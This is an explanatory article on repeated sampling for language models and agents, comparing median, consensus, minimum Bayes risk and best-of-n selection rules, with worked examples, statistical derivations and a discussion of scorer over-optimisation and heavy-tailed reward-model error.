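# Repeated Sampling for Language Model Agents: Choosing an Output by Median, Consensus or Best-of-n

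## Why outputs vary and how one is chosen from several

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same prompt several times and settling on one output. People do it because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give different outputs to the same request. Most of the differences are in wording, but some are serious. One of five answers may contain a figure that is far off, or an agent (a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results) may issue a refund on one run and refuse it on the next.

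A draw is one output that a model gives for a prompt. The candidate pool is the set of n draws, and a selection rule is the procedure that turns the pool into a single output. Some rules, such as the median or a majority vote, return what is central or common in the pool. Best-of-n returns the draw that a scorer, such as a second model or a software test, rates highest. The two approaches can return very different outputs from the same pool. Which does better depends largely on how good the scorer is and on what the user wants.

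### How a model samples its output

A model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each new token it computes a raw score, or logit, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how evenly probability spreads across tokens. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats for the next position.

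*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four possible next steps, each simplified to a single token.

| Next step | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
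| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The raw scores are the same in every column. At a temperature of 1, the agent denies the request about once in fifty runs, and at 2, about once in thirteen. Even at 1, the chance that five runs all start by looking up the order is only about one in ten.

Developers also limit which tokens can be picked at random. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes two common methods. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p, which excludes the unlikely tokens that can make text incoherent. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

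One different token can have large effects, because every later token depends on the text so far. In a chat the result may be a different phrase, but an agent's software parses the text into an action and puts the action's result into the next prompt. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" on one run and "active" or "pending" on another, so a difference of a few characters changes which customers are returned.

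### Why runs differ even at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, which removes the random pick, the same prompt often gives different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the shape of the batch (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, a difference in the last digit can swap them, and the texts diverge from there. In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI lab Thinking Machines, Horace He named changing server load, which changes batch size, as the main reason hosted models behave this way. Willison (2025), who quotes the post, notes that the lab also released code that makes one open model run deterministically.

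The effect can be large. In tests reported in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the small model gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time. Both models are now old. Rounding also affects token probabilities when the temperature is above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this variation is significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible for tokens that are almost certain or almost impossible.

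Users of many current models cannot lower the temperature. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user's error message shows that a request for a temperature of 0.1 failed because the model accepts only the default of 1. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many developers' models, says on its page *sonnet 5* that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. Anyone who wants steadier results from such models needs another method, such as choosing among several outputs.

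### How inconsistent current models are

Better models still give inconsistent answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers drew six answers per question at each provider's default settings. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same models averaged 85.8% when a family counted as solved only if all sixteen answers were right (four tries at each of the four questions).

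Most of that drop comes from the variants and relatively little from repetition. When given the same question four times, the top five models were right every time on 93.8% to 97.5% of questions, only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points below their single-try scores. The questions are also harder for models than everyday use, because the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

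Whether repeated sampling can fix a model's errors depends more on the kind of error than on the total. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. No selection rule can help when every draw is wrong. The upper limit for such rules is oracle selection, which always picks the best candidate in the pool. On questions with a right answer, oracle selection from k draws scores pass@k, the share of questions that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. For the top five models, going from one attempt to the best of four adds between 0.1 and 1.4 points. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it adds about 15 points, from 68.7% to 83.6%. On easy questions with a single right answer, a selection rule can therefore add very little to the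 strongest models' scores. Open-ended work is different because two acceptable answers can still differ a lot in how well they suit the person who asked.

### Repeatability, extremes and fit

A user who complains that a model is inconsistent may want one of three things: the same output each time, no wildly wrong outputs, or an output that fits their own needs. These goals are easy to confuse, and a change that helps with one can have no effect on the others or make them harder to reach.

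Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) show in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* that a model can answer consistently and still often be wrong. They asked older open models each multiple-choice question ten times, and called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model was consistent on 74% of general-knowledge questions, but on 33% of all questions its consistent answer was wrong. Sampling again would not have exposed those errors, and a majority vote would have selected the wrong answers.

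In their data, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the share of questions Llama-3-8B answered consistently from 53% to 11%, and its average accuracy from 59% to 43%. But the answers that stayed consistent at the higher temperature were right 94% of the time, compared with 81% at the lower one. Agreement among varied samples seems to be better evidence that an answer is right than agreement among samples that had little chance to differ.

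A selection rule can be repeatable and avoid extremes but still return an output that doesn't fit the user's needs. For example, a contractor who bids at a fixed price may want a cautious, high estimate of the work, because the contractor pays for any overrun. A rule that always returns a typical estimate would consistently give this contractor a lower figure than they want.

### The selection rules on one example

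In an invented example, a company asks an agent how many hours a software upgrade will take. Five samples give estimates of 38 hours (rated 0.62 by a scorer), 41 (0.70), 42 (0.66), 45 (0.71) and 400 (0.83). The upgrade actually takes 44 hours. The 400-hour estimate is a mistake, but it comes with a long, itemised plan, and this scorer gives such plans high ratings.

The mean of the five estimates is 113.2 hours, which is far from all of them. The median, the middle number when the estimates are in order, is 42 hours. If the mistaken estimate had been 4,000 hours instead of 400, the median would still be 42, but the mean would rise to 833.2. Best-of-5 returns 400, the worst estimate in the pool, because the scorer rates it highest. Drawing more candidates could make the result worse by adding more errors that the scorer rates highly, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

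In another case, the five estimates are the same, but the company has ten offices and the upgrade has to cover all of them. Four of the estimates covered only one office. The fifth, 400 hours, covered all ten, which need about 410 hours. A scorer that checks each estimate against the company's needs gives ratings of 0.31, 0.35, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.92. Best-of-5 again returns 400, which is right this time. The median is again 42, so a company that used it would plan for about a tenth of the work.

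| Selection rule | What it returns when 400 is a slip | What it returns when 400 is right |
|---|---|---|
| A single draw at random | 400 one time in five | 400 one time in five |
| Mean | 113.2 | 113.2 |
| Median of values | 42 | 42 |
| Majority vote, after rounding to the nearest ten | 40 | 40 |
| Best-of-5 | 400 | 400 |
| Oracle selection | 45 | 400 |

Majority vote keeps the answer that appears most often. It requires answers that can match, and all five here differ, so they have to be rounded before the vote. Users can't run oracle selection because it requires knowing the true answer, but it serves as a benchmark in experiments.

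The company can't tell from the five numbers alone whether a rare answer is a mistake or a success. The median and the majority vote both favor the common answer, which protects the company if the rare answer is wrong but misleads it if the rare answer is right. Best-of-n can select a rare success and reject a rare mistake, but only if the scorer can distinguish them. The company can also improve the outputs before selection by steering, which means stating the user's preferences and circumstances in the prompt. If the company had made clear that it meant all ten offices, most of the draws would probably have been near 400, and so would the median.

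### What a scorer is

Three kinds of scorer are common. A test checks something definite, such as whether a program runs and gives the expected result. A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to give the preferred one a higher score. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to grade or compare responses.

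Reward models and prompted judges have different weaknesses. A reward model's standard comes from its training data, which usually pools the preferences of many people and so may fit none of them exactly. Changing that standard normally means training the model again. A judge's standard can be changed by adding a sentence to its instructions, such as a description of a particular user. But a judge often gives coarse grades that leave several candidates tied, and its grades can vary between runs because a language model generates them. Both methods can reward length or confident presentation over substance.

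A judge's performance also depends on the information it receives. Kelly and colleagues used a judge to grade their exam, and a second model that audited the answers marked wrong flagged only 3% as possibly right. But their judge received the correct answer or a grading rubric with each response, whereas a scorer choosing among draws in ordinary use rarely has an answer key.

### Four things called a median

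"Median" has several meanings, which lead to different outputs. The median of values applies when each draw is, or contains, a number or an ordered grade such as "low", "medium" or "high". With an even number of draws, it can be a value that none of the draws contains. For example, the median of 38, 41, 42 and 45 is 41.5.

Essays, plans and programs have no natural order, so they have no median. The nearest equivalent is the central candidate, or medoid, which is the draw most similar on average to the others. Computer scientists usually find it through minimum Bayes risk decoding. *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (Heineman, Dou and Xu, 2024) defines this as choosing the candidate with the highest expected utility when all the candidates serve as references. The chosen candidate is the draw y_i with the largest average of u(y_i, y_j) over the draws y_j in the pool,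 where u measures how well one output agrees with another. If u is 1 when two draws reach the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes a majority vote, also known as self-consistency.

The output chosen depends on u. For the five estimates, the draw with the smallest total distance to the others is 42, which is also the median. With squared distance, it is 45, because the large gap to 400 weighs more heavily. There are more options for text. Heineman and colleagues compare translations with a trained quality metric, but they compare programs by running them and seeing which programs' results agree most often, so two programs with almost no lines in common can count as similar.

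In a third sense, the median is the candidate with the middle score. In the first version of the example, that is the estimate of 41 hours, which scored 0.70. This rule passes over the highest-scoring candidate, so it discards the main benefit of a good scorer. It also doesn't guarantee a typical output, since an unusual draw can receive a middling score.

The median can also combine several scores for one candidate. Suppose that three judges with differently worded prompts rate the 400-hour plan 0.83, 0.41 and 0.38. Its median score is 0.41, and if the other ratings stay the same, best-of-5 now returns 45. The selection rule is still best-of-n, but the scorer is steadier. Scale, an AI data company, reports that its judges' results on the same test shifted by as much as 10% to 15% from one day to the next, and that combining three such judges cut the variance by at least half. Pooling does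 much less to correct an error that all the judges share. If all three overrate long, itemised plans and give the 400-hour plan 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85, its median score is 0.83 and best-of-5 still returns 400.

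## What theory predicts for the median and other consensus rules

The median, the majority vote and other consensus rules work well or badly depending on why the draws differ. If the draws scatter at random around a good answer, the middle of the pool is usually better than a single draw, and statisticians can calculate by how much. If most draws contain the same mistake, the middle of the pool will contain it too.

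### How spread shrinks with more draws

Suppose estimates for a job scatter around a centre with variance σ², the average squared distance from the centre. Its square root, σ, is the standard deviation. The mean of n independent draws has variance σ²/n, so averaging four draws halves the standard deviation, and halving it again takes sixteen draws in total.

For the median, the result depends on how tightly the draws cluster near the middle. Let m be the median of everything the model might output for the prompt, and f(m) the density there, meaning the share of draws per unit of distance. About half of the n draws fall below m, but the count varies from pool to pool with a standard deviation of √n/2. Moving a small distance d along the scale passes about n·f(m)·d draws. To make up a surplus of √n/2 draws, the middle of the pool therefore has to shift by 1/(2√n·f(m)). Squaring this gives the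 variance:

Var(median) ≈ 1 / (4n·f(m)²)

*Asymptotic Relative Efficiency* (Jordan and Mania, 2014) applies the formula to two distributions. For normal draws, which follow a bell curve, the median's variance is π/2, or about 1.57, times the mean's. For Laplace draws, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median's variance is half the mean's. The table adds two cases with more extreme draws.

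| Distribution of the draws | n × variance of the mean | n × variance of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 1 | 1 | 1.57 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Normal, but one draw in fifty comes from a curve ten times as wide | 2.98 | 1.63 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | no finite value | 2.47 |

In the third row, a 2% share of wild draws nearly triples the mean's variance but barely changes the median's. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that the mean of a thousand draws is as scattered as one draw. The median still converges as the sample grows, because the median's formula requires a non-zero density at the median but not a finite variance, as Miller explains in *The Probability Lifesaver* (2015).

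These figures are for large pools, but most people draw only a few candidates. With five draws, the median's exact variance is 1.43 times the mean's for normal draws and 0.88 times the mean's for Laplace draws. The choice between median and mean therefore matters less with five draws than with a large pool, unless some draws are far off.

### Rare faults and common faults

Users often care more about bad outputs than about variance. Let p be the probability that a single draw is too high by some standard, such as more than double the true figure. The median of five is too high only if at least three of the draws are, which happens with probability

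10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵

| Chance that one draw is too high | Chance for the median of 5 | Chance for the median of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

Taking the median makes a fault less frequent when the chance of it in a single output is below one half, and the reduction is large for rare faults. If the chance is above one half, the median makes the fault more frequent, and a larger pool increases it further. For example, if a company's model usually omits nine of its ten offices, taking a median would produce the wrong estimate more often than using a single output.

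The median can be right even when most draws are wrong, if the errors fall on both sides of the correct value. If 30% of draws are too high and another 30% too low, the median of five is wrong about 33% of the time, compared with 60% for a single draw. Majority voting can also pick the right answer when most draws are wrong. A correct answer that only 40% of draws give will usually win a large vote if the wrong draws are spread across enough alternatives that none is as common.

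### Random error and shared error

Both calculations assume independent draws. For a fixed prompt this is close to true, because the software picks the tokens of each draw with fresh random numbers. But independent draws can still centre on the wrong value. If a job takes 44 hours and the model's estimates centre on 60, the median of a thousand draws will be very close to 60.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separate the two kinds of error. They write the error of draw k on question j as

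e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

Here μ is the model's overall bias, c_j is the further error that all its draws on question j share, and u_jk is the random part of one draw. If every draw shifts by the same amount, the mean and the median shift by that amount too, so both rules leave μ and c_j unchanged. If A is the variance of c_j across questions and B is the average variance of the random part, the mean of n draws has an expected squared error of μ² + A + B/n, and only B/n shrinks as n grows.

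The ratio ρ = A/(A+B) is the shared part's fraction of the variance. It is also the correlation between the errors of two draws on the same question, measured across many questions. It determines the effective sample size, which is the number of fully independent draws that would do as well as the n real ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

| ρ | 5 draws | 10 draws | 30 draws | Upper limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
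| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated ρ from 2.51 million answers by 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough order of magnitude. The median ρ across models was 0.906, so thirty draws were equivalent to about 1.1 independent draws, and combining them reduced the error by less than 2% compared with a single draw. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning modes off, so current reasoning models may have a different ρ.

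Ten draws can be worth only 1.1 even when they don't copy one another. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error on each question and run, the errors of different draws had almost no correlation (between −0.01 and 0.03). Ten draws cut the variance of the random part by a factor of ten, but at ρ = 0.9 that part is only a tenth of the total variance, so the total falls from 1 to 0.91.

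*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) also estimates correlation on single problems, but its results are less useful. It reports negative correlations on all 19 competition mathematics problems where the calculation was possible, and concludes that errors there were already uncorrelated. However, its formula gives −1/(n−1) for n attempts, whatever the split between right and wrong votes. The values it reports (−0.5 for three attempts, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen) would therefore have been the same for any model.

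The random part can also be tiny. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual voters would vote. Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. For the worst-served group of voters, the error from five runs was statistically indistinguishable from the error from one.

Shared error affects votes slightly differently. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a majority vote still converges on the truth if shared causes never push a voter's chance of being right below one half. On questions where they do, voting makes accuracy worse. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time on 80 of them and 30% of the time on the other 20. A single draw gets 78 right on average. A majority of five gets about 83, but a majority of fifteen gets 81, and a very large pool gets 80 because it gets all 20 hard questions wrong.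 Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as the pool grows.

Using different models removes some of the shared error but not most of it. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, draws from different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes thirty of them equivalent to 1.65 independent draws. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine different judge models was equivalent to little more than two independent votes, and that the last four judges added only 0.22 of a vote.

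### Minimum Bayes risk as the general form

The mean, the median and the majority vote all choose the output with the lowest expected loss, and they differ in how they measure loss. The general method is minimum Bayes risk decoding. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, define the risk of a candidate y′ as its expected loss over the model's possible outputs. Nobody can add up the loss over every possible text, so in practice the software averages it over the draws:

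Risk(y′) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i L(y_i, y′)

L(y_i, y′) is the loss from returning y′ if draw y_i were the right answer. The choice of L determines the rule:

- With squared error, the total Σ(y_i − a)² is lowest where its slope, −2Σ(y_i − a), is zero. That point is the mean.
- With absolute error, moving the answer up by one unit adds a unit of distance from every draw below it and removes one from every draw above it. The total stops falling when equal numbers lie on each side, which is the median.
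- With exact match, the loss counts the draws that give a different answer, so the rule is the majority vote.

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model predicts the star rating of a product review. The model assigns a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five stars. The table shows the expected loss for each choice.

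| Answer | Chance of not matching exactly | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (most common) | **0.6** | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| 3 (median) | 0.7 | **1.4** | 2.8 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 1.0 | 1.44 | **2.76** |

Each rule does best on a different measure. The vote suits a user who needs the exact rating, while the median or the mean suits one who only wants to be close.

The loss can be asymmetric. If each hour of underestimate costs a fixed-price contractor three times as much as an hour of overestimate, the best answer is the point with three-quarters of the draws below it, not the median. For the earlier pool of 38, 41, 42, 45 and 400 hours, that rule returns 45 instead of 42, which is more cautious but still not inflated by the 400.

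For text, the usual choice is a measure of similarity, which makes the rule return the central candidate. Suppose that four draws propose plans for a software upgrade. Plans A and B both test the upgrade on a spare server first, C goes straight to the live server, and D replaces the software with another product. An invented similarity measure gives these values:

| | A | B | C | D | Average with the others |
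|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.13 |

A is the central candidate. D comes last because it is unlike the others. The calculation does not measure whether replacing the software is a good idea.

Faults in the similarity measure also affect which candidate is chosen as central. Bertsch and colleagues cite studies in which selection by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, favoured short sentences. Selection by COMET, a trained translation metric, led to more errors in names and numbers because such errors barely change its score.

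Lukasik and colleagues point out that even with a good measure, the method makes two approximations. It uses the model's distribution of answers in place of the true one, and it estimates the model's distribution from a limited number of draws. For text, *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) takes the ideal target to be the distribution of texts that people would write. More draws reduce the sampling error but not the gap between the model's distribution and the human one.

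A scorer can supply some of the missing information. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) describes a vote in which each draw counts in proportion to its reward. In the earlier example where 400 hours was a slip, the ratings of the three estimates that round to 40 add up to 1.98, against 0.83 for 400. Where 400 was right, those three ratings are low but still add up to 0.96, against 0.92 for 400. The weighted vote returns 40 both times, which corrects the scorer's error in the first case but overrides its correct high rating of 400 in the second.

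### Pools with two peaks

Consensus rules work best when the draws form one cluster, but an ambiguous prompt may produce two. Suppose the model is equally likely to assume one office and estimate about 42 hours, or to assume ten offices and estimate about 410. With an odd number of draws, the median falls in whichever cluster has more draws, so it can change by hundreds of hours from one set of draws to the next. With four draws of 41, 43, 408 and 412, the median is 225.5, which is wrong under either reading of the prompt.

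The variance formula is consistent with this, because f(m)² is in the denominator and the density between the peaks is close to zero. Extra draws help only slowly when the groups are nearly equal in size. If 45% of draws belong to the upper group, the median of five draws falls in that group 41% of the time, and the median of 51 falls there about 24% of the time.

With text, the central candidate can be a muddled compromise. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a support agent whose customer has a faulty router. The prompt tells the agent to write either a list of repair steps or an email asking for a replacement, but not both. Most candidates follow the instruction. Standard selection picks a candidate that mixes a few steps with a line for an email, because that candidate partly resembles all the others.

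To see why, suppose the pool has two lists, two emails and one mixture. Texts of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, a list and an email 0.1, and the mixture has 0.5 with everything. Each list or email then averages (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375, while the mixture averages 0.5 and wins. If similarities below 0.6 count as zero, the lists and emails score 0.2 and the mixture scores 0. Eikema and colleagues propose adjustments of this kind, meant to make the rule select the best member of one group. On pools they built to contain several kinds of response, the response selected with two standard similarity measures was the best in its own group in only 36% and 48% of cases.

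### Medians taken field by field

Agents often return structured outputs, such as a plan with a start date, a duration and an end date. Taking the median of each field separately can combine parts that don't belong together. In this invented example, all three draws are consistent:

| | Start | Days of work | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | day 2 | 10 | day 12 |
| Draw 2 | day 10 | 1 | day 11 |
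| Draw 3 | day 9 | 9 | day 18 |
| Median of each field | day 9 | 9 | day 12 |

The combined plan is impossible because it starts on day 9, takes nine days and ends on day 12. The central candidate avoids this problem because it is always one complete draw. If distance is the sum of the differences across the three fields, the central candidate is draw 3.

Combining fields can still be the better choice when they don't constrain one another. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) use the example of which oceans border the United States, with the Pacific and the Atlantic as the reference answer (this omits the Arctic, which borders Alaska). If three draws answer "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Pacific and Atlantic", a majority vote on each ocean returns both reference oceans, although only one draw named both. But if the draws are "Pacific",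 "Atlantic" and "Indian", no ocean has a majority and the combined answer is empty. Tomov and colleagues regard that as a useful way for a model to abstain when it is uncertain, though it would be less useful to an agent that has to fill in a form.

### Users whose taste lies away from the centre

A consensus rule can also work as intended and still return something the user doesn't want. Suppose a model's replies to a prompt have normally distributed lengths, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and the user wants about 80 words. The expected squared distance from the user's ideal is (200 − 80)² plus the variance of the output. The square root of that expected squared distance is 130 words for a single draw and about 121 for the median of 25 draws, and no number of draws brings it below 120.

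Taking the median also nearly eliminates the occasional good fit. About one draw in 44 is shorter than 100 words, but the median of five draws is that short in only about one pool in 9,000.

Whether this matters depends on whom the output is for. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what share of a group would find a comment toxic. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own judgements. A central estimate suits this task because the target is the group's average. An individual member can be far from that average, and the estimate doesn't show in which direction. If the user asks for "about 80 words", the draws may centre near 80, and taking the median then brings the output closer to what the user wants.

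## What theory predicts for best-of-n with an imperfect scorer

Unlike a consensus rule, best-of-n can serve a user who needs an answer far from the model's typical one. But it makes everything the scorer ranks highly more common, including mistakes. Theory gives exact limits on this increase and shows when drawing more samples stops helping.

### How best-of-n changes the distribution of outputs

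Assume that no two outputs receive the same score. Give each output a rank u, the share of the model's draws that score no higher than it does. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The slope of that curve is

n·u^(n−1)

and this is the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output with rank u. With 16 draws, the factor is 16 at the very top, 1 at a rank of 0.83, and 1/2,048 in the middle. Only the top 17% of outputs become more common.

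If ties are impossible, the highest-scoring of n draws outscores a fresh draw with probability n/(n+1), because each of the n+1 draws is equally likely to have the highest score. That is 83% for five draws and 94% for sixteen. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that n/(n+1) is an upper limit when ties can occur. For example, if the scorer is a pass-or-fail test and half of all draws pass, best-of-5 returns a passing draw 97% of the time. Its win rate against a fresh draw is only 73%, counting a tie as half a win, because the fresh draw often passes too.

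Researchers measure how far a rule moves the outputs away from the model's own distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of its probability under best-of-n divided by its probability in a single draw, then average over the outputs that best-of-n returns. The logarithm of the factor above is log n + (n−1)·log u, and log u averages −1/n for the chosen draw, so the divergence is

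log n − (n−1)/n

At n = 16 the divergence is 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so a typical returned output is roughly six times as likely under best-of-16 as in a single draw. The divergence grows slowly, reaching 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws there are. The formula is nearly exact when every output is rare enough that the pool is unlikely to contain duplicates, which makes it more accurate for essays and plans than for yes-or-no answers.

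### Rare outputs with high scores

A low divergence is often taken as a sign that the model's ordinary behaviour has survived, but it is an average and can hide a large change in a rare output. Best-of-n can return an output only if the pool contains it. If a single draw produces the output with probability p, best-of-n returns it with a probability of at most

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

The limit is exact for an output that the scorer ranks above everything else. If one draft in 1,000 contains an invented reference that the scorer ranks above all other drafts, best-of-16 returns such a draft 1.6% of the time, best-of-100 9.5% of the time, and best-of-1,000 63% of the time.

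The same rule can also remove a fault almost completely. The table compares best-of-n with the median for a fault that appears in 10% of draws. The figures for the median are the ones given earlier, where the fault was an estimate that was too high.

| Selection rule | 5 draws | 15 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, faulty draws score highest | 41% | 79% |
| Best-of-n, the fault has no effect on scores | 10% | 10% |
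| Best-of-n, faulty draws score lowest | 0.001% | almost 0 |
| Median of values | 0.86% | 0.003% |

The median protects moderately well against a fault even when nothing is known about the fault. Best-of-n does better than the median if the scorer detects the fault, and much worse if it gives faulty outputs higher scores.

### What a moderately good scorer achieves

Most scorers fall between these extremes. A simple model of one assumes that, among draws for the same prompt, the score S and the user's true preference Q both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is r. Then

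Q = r·S + √(1−r²)·E

where E is the part of the preference that the scorer misses. Selection changes S but leaves E as random as before. If the chosen draw's score has mean m and variance v, its true quality has mean r·m and variance r²·v + (1−r²).

For the highest of five scores, m is 1.16 and v is 0.45. With r = 0.5, best-of-5 therefore raises average true quality by 0.58 standard deviations and cuts its variance by only 14%, to 0.86. For the middle of five scores, m is 0 and v is 0.29, so choosing the middle-scored candidate leaves average true quality unchanged and cuts its variance by 18%.

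| Correlation r | Gain in quality, best-of-5 | Cut in variance, best-of-5 | Cut in variance, middle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 14% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 35% | 46% |
| 1.0 | 1.16 | 55% | 71% |

Best-of-n therefore mainly raises average quality. With a weak scorer, either rule makes quality only slightly more consistent, and drawing more samples helps little. At r = 0.5, even unlimited samples can't cut the variance in quality by more than 25%, because the other 75% comes from things the scorer doesn't measure.

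Best-of-n still prevents many bad outputs because it raises the average. A single draw has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations worse than the model's average. Best-of-5 with r = 0.5 reduces this to about 0.3%, while choosing the middle-scored candidate reduces it only to 1.4%. A user who wants to avoid poor outputs may therefore prefer best-of-n even though its results vary slightly more.

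The scores overstate the benefit. At r = 0.5, the highest-scoring of five draws outscores a fresh draw 83% of the time, but the user would prefer it only about two-thirds of the time. For sixteen draws, the figures are 94% and 74%. The correlation also has to hold among draws for the same prompt. A scorer can agree well with users across many prompts because it detects which tasks went well overall, and still be poor at ranking five similar answers to one question.

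### When the top score is mostly error

In the normal model, true quality keeps rising with the number of draws, but more and more slowly. It rises by 0.88 standard deviations with 16 draws and by 1.62 with 1,000. This depends on the errors having light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what happens when the errors have heavier tails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

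The score is U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the scorer's error. The error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Kwa and colleagues study outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold without limit. Best-of-n with a large pool behaves similarly, because its pick usually comes from about the top 1/n of scores.

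If the scorer's error X is independent of true quality V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the selected output falls back to that of a single draw as n grows. If X is independent of V but has a tail lighter than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

A draft's score is its quality plus the scorer's error, so a high score can come from either or both. Suppose a draft scores 10, and quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the error has the same distribution, a quality of 5 and an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 and an error of 10. Now suppose instead that the error is always at least 1 and its probability density falls as 1/x³. The draft with a quality of 0 is then about 34,000 times as likely as the even split, because a huge error is now much more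 likely than an exceptional draft.

| Score of the draft | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the draft with the higher score is the worse choice on average.

A small divergence from the model's own distribution does not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores have heavy tails, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score and still be arbitrarily close to the model's own. To raise the average score by about c, it only needs to give a probability of about c/t to outputs that score above some very large t. The divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the high scores are errors, true quality barely changes.

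Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were close to a normal distribution. Its scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A targeted search found strings that it scored higher than ordinary text, but they were too improbable for sampling ever to produce. These results are fairly reassuring about those two models, which are now old, though light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed.

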